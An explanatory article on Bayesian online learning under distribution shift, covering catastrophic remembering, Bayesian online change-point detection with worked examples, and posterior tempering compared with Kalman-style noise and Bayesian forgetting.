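# Detecting unknown distribution shifts in online learning with Bayesian change-point inference and tempered updates

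## Why does a Bayesian model stop adapting when its data change?

Online learning trains a statistical model on data that arrive over time. The model updates its parameters on each new batch without retraining on all the past data. Typical applications are robots, self-driving cars and trading programs, which keep receiving data long after their initial training. The process that generates the data can change during that time. The model must then adapt quickly enough that its predictions fit the new conditions, but not so quickly that it loses earlier information that still applies.

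A Bayesian model balances old and new data by tracking the uncertainty of each parameter, so that new data move the most uncertain ones most. In the standard method, certainty mostly accumulates, so new data tend to move the parameters less over time. *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning* (Li, Boyd and colleagues, 2020; published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021) proposes testing each batch of data for a change and, when the test finds one, weakening what the model learned before it.

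The data can change in two main ways. One is *concept drift*, a change in the relation between inputs and targets, that is, in p(y|x), the probability of target y given input x. For example, one dataset that Li and colleagues use holds 36 months of readings from chemical gas sensors, and a model has to predict the concentration of acetaldehyde from them. As the sensors drift, the same reading comes to indicate a different concentration.

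In *covariate drift*, the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, fog changes the images that a classifier receives, but a picture of a truck still shows a truck. Covariate drift can harm a model because the model's estimate of p(y|x) is accurate mainly for inputs like those it has already seen. The drift can be slow or sudden. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026) covers both cases. Its main experiments use image corruptions that build up gradually, and a further test uses fog, zoom blur, pixelation or heavy JPEG compression that sets in suddenly.

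Users seldom get warning of either kind of shift. Li and colleagues therefore treat the timing, frequency and size of the shifts as unknown, and allow each shift to be instantaneous or gradual.

### Each posterior becomes the next prior

A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over its parameters rather than a single best guess. The *prior* is the distribution before a batch of data, and the *likelihood* is the probability of the batch under each possible setting of the parameters. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the *posterior*, the distribution after the batch. The rescaling divides by the *evidence*, the model's overall probability for the batch before the update, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior.

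For parameters θ and batches D₁, D₂ and so on, Bayes' rule then takes a recursive form:

p(θ | D₁, …, Dₜ) ∝ p(θ | D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁) × p(Dₜ | θ)

The first factor on the right is the previous posterior, which now serves as the prior. We can discard the old data because that distribution already contains all their information about θ. *Variational Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2017) observes that online updating follows from Bayes' rule alone.

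For example, suppose a Bayesian model estimates the unknown mean of a stream of numbers with a noise variance of 1, starting from a flat prior, which favours no value of the mean over any other. After 25 observations that average 0, the posterior is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/25, or 0.04. The inverse of the variance, called the *precision*, is 25 and measures how tightly the posterior concentrates. Each new observation adds exactly 1 to the precision, and the new posterior mean is an average of the old mean and the new observation, weighted by their precisions.

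The predictive distribution for the next number is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.04, which combines the noise and the remaining uncertainty about the mean. Its density is about 0.39 at 0 and 0.24 at 1, so a single observation of 1 is barely surprising.

### The delay grows with the past

Suppose the true mean now moves to 1. The prior has the weight of 25 observations, so if the first new observation equals 1, the posterior mean rises to 1/26, or about 0.04. After n new observations that average 1, the posterior mean is n/(25 + n). It takes 25 of them to reach 0.5, halfway to the new mean, and 225 to reach 0.9.

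Nothing is special about 25. With N observations before the shift, the model needs N more to get halfway and 9N more to get nine-tenths of the way:

| Observations before the shift | Posterior variance at the shift | Move after one new observation of 1 | New observations to reach 0.5 | New observations to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 25 | 225 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 100 | 900 |
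| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

So the longer a model has run without trouble, the worse it copes when trouble comes.

The posterior not only adapts slowly but also keeps narrowing while it is wrong. After 25 old and 25 new observations, its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.02, which is a standard deviation of about 0.14. The true value, 1, is three and a half standard deviations from the mean. It takes another 107 observations to bring the true value within two standard deviations.

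The reason is visible in the update formulas that Li and colleagues derive for linear regression with known noise variance σ². There the precision is a matrix Λ, the posterior mean follows from a vector η (the precision times the mean), and an observation with input vector x and target y changes them to

Λ + x xᵀ/σ² and η + y x/σ².

The target y does not appear in the first expression, so an observation that contradicts everything before it narrows the posterior exactly as much as one that fits. A model that also estimated the noise variance would react to the contradiction, but it would adjust the wrong quantity. In the example above, it would estimate the noise variance at about 1.25 instead of 1, and its estimate of the mean would still be 0.5.

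A Bayesian learner can also adapt slowly when it chooses between distinct explanations instead of averaging numbers. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), a theoretical study of investors who learn the probabilities of market states, shows this for a learner with a finite list of candidate models. Even if the list contains both the old and the new distribution, a single shift can make the learner fall behind an investor who knew the sequence of distributions in advance, by an amount that grows in proportion to the total running time.

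While the old distribution holds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of its model rises at a steady average rate, equal to the relative entropy between the two models (a measure of how different two distributions are). After the shift, it falls at a steady average rate too. Suppose the mean can only be 0 or 1. Each observation from the old stream adds 0.5 on average to the log-odds for 0, so 25 of them bring the log-odds to 12.5, or odds of about 270,000 to 1. Each observation from the new stream subtracts 0.5 on average, so the learner needs 25 of them to return to even odds. It then switches quickly, which the averaging learner never does, but the delay before that is as long as the period before the shift.

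### Variational continual learning

In a neural network with many thousands of weights, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. The standard substitute is *variational continual learning* (VCL), which Nguyen and colleagues introduced. It restricts the posterior to a manageable family, in their case a separate normal distribution for each weight, and picks the member q of that family that maximises

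E_q[log p(Dₜ | θ)] − KL(q ‖ qₜ₋₁).

The first term is the average fit to the new batch. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises moving away from the previous approximate posterior qₜ₋₁. The q that maximises the objective then becomes the next prior, unchanged.

The KL penalty protects old knowledge. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by a distance d, with its variance held at v, adds a penalty of d²/(2v), so the penalty for a given shift is larger when a weight's variance is small. In the running example, moving the mean from 0 to 1 adds a penalty of 1/(2 × 0.04), which is again 12.5, and each new observation of 1 offsets 0.5 of it. After n such observations, the mean that best balances the penalty against the fit to the new data is n/(25 + n), as before. VCL uses the same arithmetic as exact updating, but applies it to each weight separately and with approximations.

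Nguyen and colleagues designed VCL to prevent the opposite problem, *catastrophic forgetting*, in which an ordinary neural network trained on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned on earlier ones. They wanted a single network that would do well on every task so far. Because they worried that repeated approximation might make the model forget old tasks, they also offered a version that revisits a *coreset*, a small store of representative old data. They noted that too much stability leaves a model unable to adapt. But they intended VCL to retain every task, so some of the criticism of VCL under drift is about using it for a purpose they did not have in mind.

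### Catastrophic remembering

In *Variational Beam Search for Novelty Detection*, a workshop paper that preceded the NeurIPS one, Li, Boyd and colleagues (2020) call the failure under drift *catastrophic remembering*. Unlike forgetting, which shows up when a model is tested on old data, it shows up when the model is tested on new data. They explain that after a very long run of updates, the posterior narrows almost to a single point z₀. Multiplying a single point by any likelihood and rescaling returns the same point, so new data have almost no effect, however strongly they disagree with it.

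Their later paper demonstrates the effect with a straight-line fit. Li and colleagues drew 20 points from the line y = 0.7x − 0.5 and then 20 from y = −0.7x + 0.5, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the targets. Two learners received the points one at a time, with no signal when the line changed. Both started from a standard normal prior on the slope and the intercept. One used ordinary Bayesian updating, which the paper labels VCL although this model is simple enough to need no approximation. The other could *temper* its posterior (widen it before an update) whenever it inferred a change. Its prior probability of a change at each step was 0.35, and tempering multiplied the variance by 3.5.

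Both learners fitted the first line well after 20 points. After the next 20, the tempering learner had moved to the second line, while the ordinary one, in the words of Li and colleagues, "cannot adapt". Its fit does change, but exact updating on 20 points from each line puts it near the flat line y = 0, halfway between the two, which describes neither half of the data. The posterior is also narrow. At the noise variance of 0.1 that Li and colleagues report, the standard deviation of the intercept has shrunk to about 0.05, so the true intercept of 0.5 is about ten standard deviations from the estimate.

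This example is only an illustration. It plots one simulated sequence, and the change is very easy to detect because the lines differ by 1 at x = 0, ten times the spread of the noise. It does isolate the cause, because it uses exact formulas, so the result can't be due to a poor approximation or a badly tuned optimiser.

Researchers report the same problem in neural networks. In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) say that artificial networks still struggle between two extremes, catastrophic forgetting and catastrophic remembering. Their method, Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU), is itself Bayesian and updates a network's parameters according to their uncertainty. *ARCADE* (2025), a method for robots that learn their own dynamics while moving, also starts from the observation that repeated Bayesian updates can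 carry outdated information across a change of regime.

### The assumption of fixed parameters

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, give good reason to think that Bayes' rule handles new information soundly. They define forgetting by imagining a learner that updates on data drawn from its own predictions. Such data contain nothing new, so the learner's predictions, averaged over many draws, should stay the same. If they change, the update has destroyed information. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updates pass this test for any number of steps, even when the model is wrong about the world.

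The running example shows why. An imaginary observation drawn from the model's prediction has mean 0 and variance 1.04. The updated posterior mean is that observation divided by 26, so across draws it has mean 0 and variance 1.04/676, or about 0.0015. The updated posterior variance is 1/26, or about 0.0385. These two variances add up to 0.04, the starting variance. Each draw shifts and narrows the posterior, but averaging the updated posteriors over all draws gives exactly the starting posterior.

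Sanati and colleagues also gave a linear regression learner the same four observations in different orders. The final posterior was the same for every order with exact updating, but depended on the order with a cruder normal approximation or gradient descent. VCL is also approximate, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the same posterior regardless of order, and it can forget some of what it has learned and still adapt slowly to new data.

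*Probabilistic Hash Embeddings for Online Learning of Categorical Features* (2025) presents the same property as an advantage. A learner that updates exactly, one sample at a time, ends with the posterior it would have had from seeing all the samples at once. This is desirable when the stream is stable, but it is a problem under drift because the posterior doesn't depend on the order of the samples. Twenty-five observations around 0 followed by 25 around 1 give the same posterior as the reverse order, centred on 0.5, although the current mean is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

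The estimate of 0.5 is correct under the model's assumptions. The recursion multiplies the likelihoods of all the batches using the same θ, which assumes that a single fixed mean produced all 50 numbers. If one did, their average is the best estimate of it. Bayes' rule was applied correctly, but the assumption is false, so the model has to be revised to allow θ to change.

How much past data to discard after a shift depends on how large the shift was and how long ago it happened, and the user knows neither. Suppose the observations have noise variance 1, and five have arrived since the mean moved by δ. Averaging only those five gives an expected squared error of 1/5. Including the 25 older observations gives (25δ/30)² + 1/30, where the first term comes from the outdated data and the second from noise. For δ = 1 the total is 0.73, so discarding the old data is far better. For δ below about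 0.49, keeping all the data gives the smaller error.

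## How do run-length methods detect a change point?

Run-length methods handle one of those two unknowns, the time of the shift. They keep a separate estimate for each possible time of the last change and weight each estimate by how well it has predicted the data since then. The standard version is *Bayesian online change-point detection* (BOCD).

### A stream of independent segments

BOCD assumes that the stream is divided into segments, and that all the data within a segment come from one distribution with fixed parameters. A new segment begins at each *change point*, and its parameters are drawn from the original prior, independently of earlier parameters. This is a product partition model, a class that Barry and Hartigan analysed in 1992.

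Because the segments are independent, data from before the last change carry no information about the current parameters. Predicting the next observation therefore requires knowing only when the current segment began, not when earlier changes happened. BOCD tracks this with the *run length* rₜ, the number of steps since the last change point. If a segment starts with the first observation, 20 observations allow more than 500,000 different histories of change and no change, but only 20 run lengths. A method that carries part of the old posterior across a change can't use this shortcut, because its current estimate also depends on the earlier changes.

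Fearnhead, in *Exact and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Multiple Changepoint problems*, used the independence of segments to analyse a complete dataset. In 2007, Fearnhead and Liu, in *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*, and Adams and MacKay, in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave online versions that update after every observation. Fearnhead and Liu track the time of the last change, while Adams and MacKay track the time elapsed since it, which is equivalent.

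### The hazard function

The model also needs an assumption about how long segments last. The *hazard function* H(τ) is the probability that a segment ends after exactly τ steps, given that it has lasted at least that long:

H(τ) = P(length = τ) / P(length ≥ τ).

If segments are equally likely to last 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps, the hazard rises from 1/4 to 1/3, then 1/2, then 1. Most applications use a constant hazard rate h, under which a change is equally likely at every step and segments last 1/h steps on average. Such a process is memoryless, meaning that the time since the last change has no bearing on how soon the next one comes (Gundersen, 2019, in the tutorial *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*). Adams and MacKay set h to 1/250 for daily stock returns and to 1/1,000 for weekly counts of coal-mining disasters.

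### The recursion

BOCD computes the joint probability of each run length and all the data so far. Summing over the previous run length gives

p(rₜ, x₁…xₜ) = Σ p(xₜ | rₜ, x₁…xₜ₋₁) × p(rₜ | rₜ₋₁) × p(rₜ₋₁, x₁…xₜ₋₁),

in the notation of Gundersen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection*. The factorisation needs two assumptions. The new run length depends only on the previous one, and the new observation depends only on the data in the current segment.

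A run length can only grow by one or drop to zero, so the middle factor is zero except in these two cases. The *predictive density* πₗ(xₜ) of the new observation under run length l is the evidence for xₜ under a posterior that uses only the l observations just before it, or under the original prior alone when l = 0. The sum then splits into two rules.

- Growth: p(rₜ = l+1, x₁…xₜ) = p(rₜ₋₁ = l, x₁…xₜ₋₁) × (1 − H(l+1)) × πₗ₊₁(xₜ)
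- Change: p(rₜ = 0, x₁…xₜ) = π₀(xₜ) × Σₗ p(rₜ₋₁ = l, x₁…xₜ₋₁) × H(l+1)

Each growth term comes from one previous run length, while the change term sums probability over all previous run lengths, because a segment of any length could have just ended. Dividing each term by the total of all the terms gives the probability of each run length.

BOCD makes its next prediction by averaging over the run lengths instead of picking one. With a constant hazard rate h, it gives weight h to the original prior, in case a new segment is about to start, and divides the remaining 1 − h among the existing run lengths in proportion to their probabilities. Gundersen and colleagues liken this to an exponentially weighted moving average whose weights come from the data instead of the user.

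### Three steps by hand

This example returns to the task of estimating the mean of a stream with noise variance 1. The flat prior used before no longer works, because it spreads its probability over an infinite range. Any particular observation then has a density of zero, so BOCD would never infer a change. Here, each segment's mean instead has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 9, and the hazard rate is 0.1.

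The updates work as before, except that the precision starts at 1/9 instead of 0. After l observations in the current segment, the precision is 1/9 + l, and the posterior mean is the sum of those observations divided by the precision. So BOCD only has to store a count and a sum for each run length.

Suppose the stream is 0, 0, 4, 4, with a segment starting at the first observation. When the second 0 arrives, its density is 0.126 under the original prior and 0.289 under the posterior based on the first 0. Multiplying these by the probabilities of a change (0.1) and no change (0.9) gives 0.0126 and 0.2605. After normalising, the probability of a change is 0.046.

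Then the first 4 arrives:

| Current segment | Weight before the observation | Density given to 4 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (run length 0) | 0.100 | 0.0567 | 0.00567 | 0.80 |
| 0, 4 (run length 1) | 0.042 | 0.0043 | 0.00018 | 0.03 |
| 0, 0, 4 (run length 2) | 0.858 | 0.0014 | 0.00124 | 0.17 |

The original prior is a poor predictor of 4, but the two posteriors centred on 0 are far worse, so a single observation raises the probability of a change to 0.80. An isolated outlier of 4 would have done the same. The second 4 separates the explanations further:

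| Current segment | Weight before the observation | Density given to 4 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (run length 0) | 0.100 | 0.0567 | 0.00567 | 0.027 |
| 4, 4 (run length 1) | 0.720 | 0.2775 | 0.19980 | 0.949 |
| 0, 4, 4 (run length 2) | 0.023 | 0.0731 | 0.00166 | 0.008 |
| 0, 0, 4, 4 (run length 3) | 0.157 | 0.0214 | 0.00336 | 0.016 |

BOCD now assigns 95% probability to a change at the third observation, which is where the change occurred. Its estimate of the current mean, averaged over the four run lengths, is 3.75. Ordinary Bayesian updating with the same prior and data gives 1.95.

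These steps label run lengths differently from Adams and MacKay's algorithm. If a change has just happened, the tables use the original prior to score the new observation, as Fearnhead and Liu do. Adams and MacKay score it under the old run in both the growth and the change rule, so the new segment starts one observation later. The inference is equivalent, but under their labelling a change appears at run length 1, and run length 0 can't be used as an alarm. Youssef (2026) points out in *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* that with a constant hazard rate, the predictive densities cancel, so the probability of run length 0 equals the hazard rate whatever the data are.

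Youssef came across this when auditing a network intrusion detector. An earlier description of the detector defined its anomaly score as the probability of run length 0, though its code computed a different score. In a test with a hazard rate of 0.001, this probability stayed at 0.001 even when the mean jumped by six standard deviations. The cancellation fails once the software starts cutting off long run lengths, which this detector did after 500 observations. From then on the probability fluctuated, averaging 0.011 and at times reaching 1.

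### The growing list of run lengths

The list of hypotheses had two entries after the second observation, three after the third and four after the fourth. Each step lengthens every existing run by one and adds a new run of length zero. Entries never merge, because each uses a different set of observations. The work per step therefore grows in proportion to the number of observations so far, and the total work grows with the square of that number. A stream of a million observations needs about 500 billion updates.

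Most of these hypotheses soon have negligible probability. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the tail of the run-length distribution once its total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average computation per step then depends on the typical run length instead of the number of observations so far. But Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget*, note that in the worst case the list of hypotheses still grows with the number of observations. They keep a list of fixed size and drop the least probable hypothesis whenever a new one arrives. In their tests, accuracy was stable with as few as ten hypotheses.

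Fearnhead and Liu prune hypotheses at random without changing their expected probabilities. They keep every hypothesis whose probability is above a threshold α. A hypothesis with a smaller probability w survives with probability w/α, and its weight then rises to α. The user can fix either the number of hypotheses or the threshold. Fixing the number bounds the memory, but in their simulations fixing the threshold was more accurate for the same average number of hypotheses. A fixed threshold keeps many hypotheses while the evidence is ambiguous and almost none straight after an obvious change.

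They also applied the fixed threshold to 35 million bases of human chromosome 1 to find where the share of C and G bases changes. The pruned method kept 117 hypotheses on average, while the exact method would have needed more than 3,500. The analysis took six seconds on a desktop computer.

Pruning is irreversible. In the worked example, a cutoff of 0.01 after the fourth observation would remove run length 2, the hypothesis that the segment began with the second 0. BOCD could not restore it even if later data favoured that start. Fearnhead and Liu found that such errors can accumulate, since the evidence for a change at a given time can change a lot as more data come in. The damage is usually small, because a hypothesis with a nearby starting time tends to remain.

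### Models without a closed form

The recursion works for any model that supplies the predictive densities. *BLAST* (2025), for example, adapts it to streams of images. Bach and Maloof (2010) applied the same idea in *A Bayesian Approach to Concept Drift*. They kept a probability distribution over the most recent drift point and updated it from the predictions of models trained on different blocks of consecutive data.

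The densities are the hardest part to compute because they have a simple formula only when the prior and posterior belong to the same family of distributions, as the normal distributions above do. Adams and MacKay treat only such *conjugate* models, which do not include neural networks. Even after pruning to 100 run lengths, a neural network would need 100 approximate posteriors over all its weights, each optimised separately on every new batch.

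The approximations also have to be accurate, because the recursion multiplies the densities from step to step. If a method underestimates the natural logarithm of the evidence for one run length by 0.5 at each of ten steps, the odds of that run length are about 150 times too low.

There are two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to approximate the densities more accurately. *Stein Variational Online Changepoint Detection* (2019) does this with a set of sample parameter values, which an optimiser moves until together they represent the posterior. It applies the method to neural networks, among other models. The second is to leave the network's weights out of the change-point model. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen, 2020) runs BOCD on a network's prediction scores, such as its loss on each batch. Each score is a single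 number, so the closed formulas are available again.

This second approach takes little compute, but it can detect only changes that affect the score, and it provides no posterior over the weights from which to continue learning. Titsias and colleagues used it as a baseline, and in their experiments it consistently performed worse than their method, which applies a classical likelihood-ratio test to the scores of a saved earlier copy of the network.

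### Choosing or learning the hazard rate

The user of BOCD has to choose a hazard rate, which affects how quickly the method responds. After the stream 0, 0, 4, 4, the probability of a change at the third observation is 0.95 with a hazard rate of 0.1, but only 0.34 with a rate of 0.001. At the lower rate, a third 4 raises the probability to 0.71. A low rate delays detection by a few observations when the shift is large, and by many more when it is small. A high rate makes false alarms more likely and gives the original prior more weight in every prediction, even when nothing has changed.

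The original prior also matters because it supplies the density for a change. Raising its variance from 9 to 900 lowers the density of the first 4 from 0.057 to 0.013, so choosing a very broad prior out of caution makes changes harder to detect. A prior can also make changes too easy to detect. Wang and colleagues ran the method on 21,600 minutes of traffic through a company firewall. It detected 1,280 change points with their default prior, and 86 after they set the prior's mean and scale from the first few observations. The true number is unknown, but 1,280 change points would mean an average segment of 17 minutes, compared with the 250 minutes expected under the default settings.

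Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010), in *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems*, removed the need to fix the hazard rate in advance by inferring it from the data. Mellor and Shapiro (2013), in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, describe the simplest case, in which the rate is constant but unknown. Each hypothesis now holds two numbers, the run length and the count a of change points so far. If every rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible at the start, the probability of a change at the next step is

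(a + 1)/(t + 2)

after t steps. A hypothesis with 4 changes in 100 steps therefore uses a hazard rate of 5/102, or about 0.05, while one with no changes uses about 0.01. The recursion then proceeds as before and weights the pairs by how well they predict the data.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the time elapsed, so at step 100 there are about 5,000 pairs instead of 100 run lengths, and pruning becomes more important. The estimated change rate is also rough when changes are rare. Even if the 4 changes in 100 steps were certain, the standard deviation of the inferred rate would be about 0.02, nearly half the estimate.

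### Restarting from the original prior

Even with a learned hazard rate, BOCD still relies on its other main assumption, that a change makes everything learned before it irrelevant. Under the hypothesis that the run length is 0, BOCD returns to the original prior, however long the previous segment was.

Restarting from the original prior is right when segments are unrelated. One of Adams and MacKay's datasets consists of 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, in which the mean jumps when the drill enters a new layer of rock. The average of one layer is a poor guide to the next, and a restart prevents the old layer from biasing the new estimate. Information that applies to all layers, such as the general range of the readings, belongs in the original prior, which the method reuses at every restart.

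Li and colleagues criticize most change-point models for having to relearn their parameters from scratch after a detected change. This is wasteful when most of the old knowledge still applies. For example, a classifier applied to foggy images for the first time needs some adjustment, but it doesn't need to learn again what a truck looks like. A model with one parameter can relearn it from a handful of observations, but a neural network may have to repeat most of its training.

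Small shifts are also hard to detect when the only alternative to no change is a complete restart. Suppose 25 observations average 0 and the mean then moves to 1, with the same prior and a hazard rate of 0.1. The first observation of 1 has a density of 0.24 under the old posterior and 0.12 under the original prior, so it is evidence against a change. It takes 14 observations averaging 1 before a change at the true time is as probable as no change. If the mean moves by only 0.5, the change never becomes as probable as no change, because that requires a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 at this hazard rate, and the ratio reaches at most about 1.5 to 1 however many observations arrive.

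The original prior does worse in these comparisons because it spreads its probability over means from roughly −6 to 6, leaving little near the old estimate, where a small shift would land. A better explanation would be that the mean has moved only slightly, but the assumption that segments are independent excludes it.

*Efficient Bayesian analysis of multiple changepoint models with dependence across segments* (Fearnhead and Liu, 2011) relaxes the assumption of independence across segments by letting each segment's parameters depend on those of the previous segment. This generally makes exact inference impractical, so the paper proposes an online algorithm that samples from an approximation to the posterior.

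## What does a model lose when its past updates are tempered?

If a segment's parameters depend on those of the previous segment, the model needs a rule for how much to carry over. The method of Li and colleagues keeps the old estimate but lowers the confidence in it. When the model infers a change, it raises its old posterior to a power β between 0 and 1, rescales the result to total 1, and uses that as the prior for the new batch. This step, called *tempering*, is not part of Bayes' rule. Sanati and colleagues proved that exact updating never forgets, so a modeller who wants forgetting has to add it.

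### The estimate stays and the precision shrinks

Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a normal density with mean μ and precision matrix Λ is −½ (θ − μ)ᵀ Λ (θ − μ). Raising the density to the power β multiplies its logarithm by β, which gives

−½ (θ − μ)ᵀ (βΛ) (θ − μ).

This is the logarithm of another normal density. Its mean is still μ, its precision matrix is βΛ, and its covariance matrix is the old one divided by β.

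In the running example, the noise variance is 1 and 25 observations average 0. With β = 0.25, tempering lowers the precision from 25 to 6.25 and raises the variance from 0.04 to 0.16. The estimate is still 0, but it has the weight of only 6.25 observations. If the next observation is 1, the estimate moves to 1/7.25, or about 0.14, compared with about 0.04 without tempering. Seven observations of 1 move the tempered estimate past 0.5, while the untempered model needs 26.

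The benefit depends on the size of the shift. Suppose again that the mean has moved by δ and that five observations have arrived since. The expected squared error of the new estimate is:

| Shift δ | Keep all 25 old observations | Temper them with β = 0.25 | Discard them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.207 | 0.129 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.728 | 0.360 | 0.200 |

Tempering has the smallest error of the three for shifts between about 0.22 and 0.69. Below that range it gives too little weight to old data that are still useful, and above it the old data increase the error even at a quarter of their weight.

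In this example, the average of N old observations has an expected squared error of δ² + 1/N as an estimate of the new mean. The best β therefore gives it the weight of 1/(δ² + 1/N) observations, which means β = 1/(1 + Nδ²). For a shift of 0.5, the best β is 0.14 after 25 observations but 0.004 after 1,000. A fixed β can't be right for both, and in practice nobody knows δ. Li and colleagues interpret β as the assumed strength of the shifts, and for their image classifiers they chose it from four candidate values by performance on held-out images.

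### An equal loss in every direction

The entropy of a distribution measures how uncertain it is. For a normal distribution with variance v it is ½ log(2πe v). Replacing v by v/β gives

½ log(2πe v) + ½ log(1/β),

so tempering adds ½ log(1/β), whatever the variance was before. With β = 0.25 the gain is exactly one bit, and the standard deviation doubles.

Tempering also divides the variance of every linear combination of parameters by β. For a unit vector u and covariance matrix Σ, the variance of uᵀθ goes from uᵀΣu to uᵀΣu/β. Li and colleagues describe this as removing equal amounts of information in every direction. All the correlations between parameters stay the same, and if the slope of a line was estimated ten times more precisely than its intercept, it still is.

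The total loss is considerable for a large model. With β = 2/3, the value Li and colleagues used for their image classifiers, each direction loses about 0.29 bits, so a network with 100,000 weights loses about 29,000 bits at each tempering.

Tempering reduces the model's confidence in all its parameters equally, which is a neutral choice when nobody knows what has changed. But when a change affects only a few parameters, as when one gas sensor out of many drifts, tempering needlessly makes the model less sure of all the coefficients that are still correct.

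### How much one tempering leaves

Tempering once discards much less past information than a restart in BOCD does. The table shows how much information from 1,000 observations remains under several of the tempering values Li and colleagues used.

| β | Where they used it | Weight left after one tempering | Temperings needed to reach a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Word meanings in United Nations debates | 250 | about 5 |
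| 0.5 | Word meanings in books and in the US Congress | 500 | about 10 |
| 0.67 | Image classification | 667 | about 17 |
| 0.95 | Malware detection with six change histories | 952 | about 142 |

After 1,000 observations that average 0, tempering once with β = 0.5 hardly helps the model adapt. Ten new observations of 1 move the estimate to 10/510, or 0.02, compared with 0.01 without tempering. If the model tempers before each of the ten, the estimate reaches 0.67. The old observations then have a combined weight of 0.98, and the new ones have a combined weight of 2 rather than 10, because the repeated tempering weakens them too.

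A model with a long history of updates may have to infer several changes in a row to respond to a single one. Li and colleagues saw this when tracking a basketball player's movements. Depending on the tempering parameter β, the model responded to an abrupt change with either one strong adaptation or a series of weak ones, and it adapted in both cases. They take this as a sign that a badly chosen β does limited harm. The number of inferred changes therefore need not match the number of real ones.

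A new batch has more influence relative to what the model has already learned when data arrive in large batches. In the image experiments, each batch held a third of the dataset, and the images changed every three batches. If a model tempered with β = 2/3 only at those changes, the weight of everything it had learned would level off at nine batches' worth of data just before each change and six just after. The first new batch would then have one-sixth the weight of what the model had retained.

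### Tempering at every step

A simpler method would temper before every observation, without testing for changes. If the past has the weight of n observations, it then has the weight of βn + 1 after the next one. This settles at

1/(1 − β),

which is 10 observations for β = 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. An observation that is k steps old counts as βᵏ of a new one.

Engineers have long used this rule, under the name *exponential forgetting*, to extend recursive least squares, a standard algorithm for estimating a system's parameters from a stream of measurements. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, write the precision update as R → λR + φᵀφ, where R is the precision matrix, φ is the new input and λ is the forgetting factor. With a noise variance of 1, this is the same as tempering with β = λ and then applying the earlier linear regression update.

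Constant tempering prevents the delay in adapting to a shift from growing with the amount of past data. With β = 0.9, the model moves more than halfway to a new mean after 7 observations and nine-tenths of the way after 22, whether the preceding stable run lasted 100 steps or a million.

A model that tempers its past updates at every step never becomes precise. With β = 0.9, its posterior variance settles at 0.1, however long the stream is stable. The actual variance of the estimate, which is a weighted average, is (1 − β)/(1 + β), or about 0.053, so on a stable stream the model is also less confident than it should be. *Online Spectral Density Estimation* (2025), which tracks the frequency content of a signal, encountered this problem with a forgetting factor that adapts to the data. In simulations, the factor hovered around 0.9 even when the process never changed, and the estimates were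 noisier than necessary. The remedy was a penalty that pulls the factor towards about 0.999. Tempering only after an inferred change also avoids the problem, because the posterior can keep narrowing while the stream is stable.

### Fixed noise and the return to the original prior

Tempering is one of several ways to widen a posterior. The best known comes from the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements. In its simplest form, the filter assumes that the parameter takes a random step of variance q between observations. The posterior mean stays the same, and the posterior variance increases from v to v + q.

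*Bayesian forgetting* combines the old posterior with the original prior p₀:

new prior ∝ p₀(θ)^(1−β) × posterior(θ)^β.

For a normal posterior with mean μ and variance v, and an original prior with mean μ₀ and variance v₀, the new precision is β/v + (1 − β)/v₀. The new mean is the average of μ and μ₀, weighted by these two terms, so the estimate also moves back towards μ₀.

This example compares the methods on a model with two unrelated parameters, both estimated at 1. Parameter A is well determined, with variance 0.04, and parameter B is poorly determined, with variance 1. The original prior for each has mean 0 and variance 9. The noise variance q is set to 0.12 so that fixed noise and tempering have the same effect on A.

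| Method | New variance of A | New variance of B | New estimate of A | New estimate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempering, β = 0.25 | 0.16 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed noise, q = 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.12 | 1 | 1 |
| Bayesian forgetting, β = 0.25 | 0.158 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

With fixed noise, A loses one bit of information and B loses less than a tenth of a bit. With q = 3, which gives B the same variance as tempering does, A would lose more than three bits, and its precision would fall from 25 to 0.33. No single q suits both parameters. Li and colleagues say they avoided fixed noise because of this uneven loss, and they report that tempering worked much better and more robustly in practice. They did use fixed noise in their introductory example, which is reasonable because that example tracks only the mean of a single stream, so the loss can't differ between parameters.

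One advantage of fixed noise over tempering is that it describes something that could happen, since a parameter can take random steps of variance 0.12. To reproduce tempering in the table, A would have to take steps of variance 0.12 and B steps of variance 3, only because the model's estimate of B was less certain, but the way a parameter really moves doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no rule for how the parameters move from one step to the next corresponds to tempering. Tempering is a rule about how far to trust old conclusions, and it has to be justified by how well it works.

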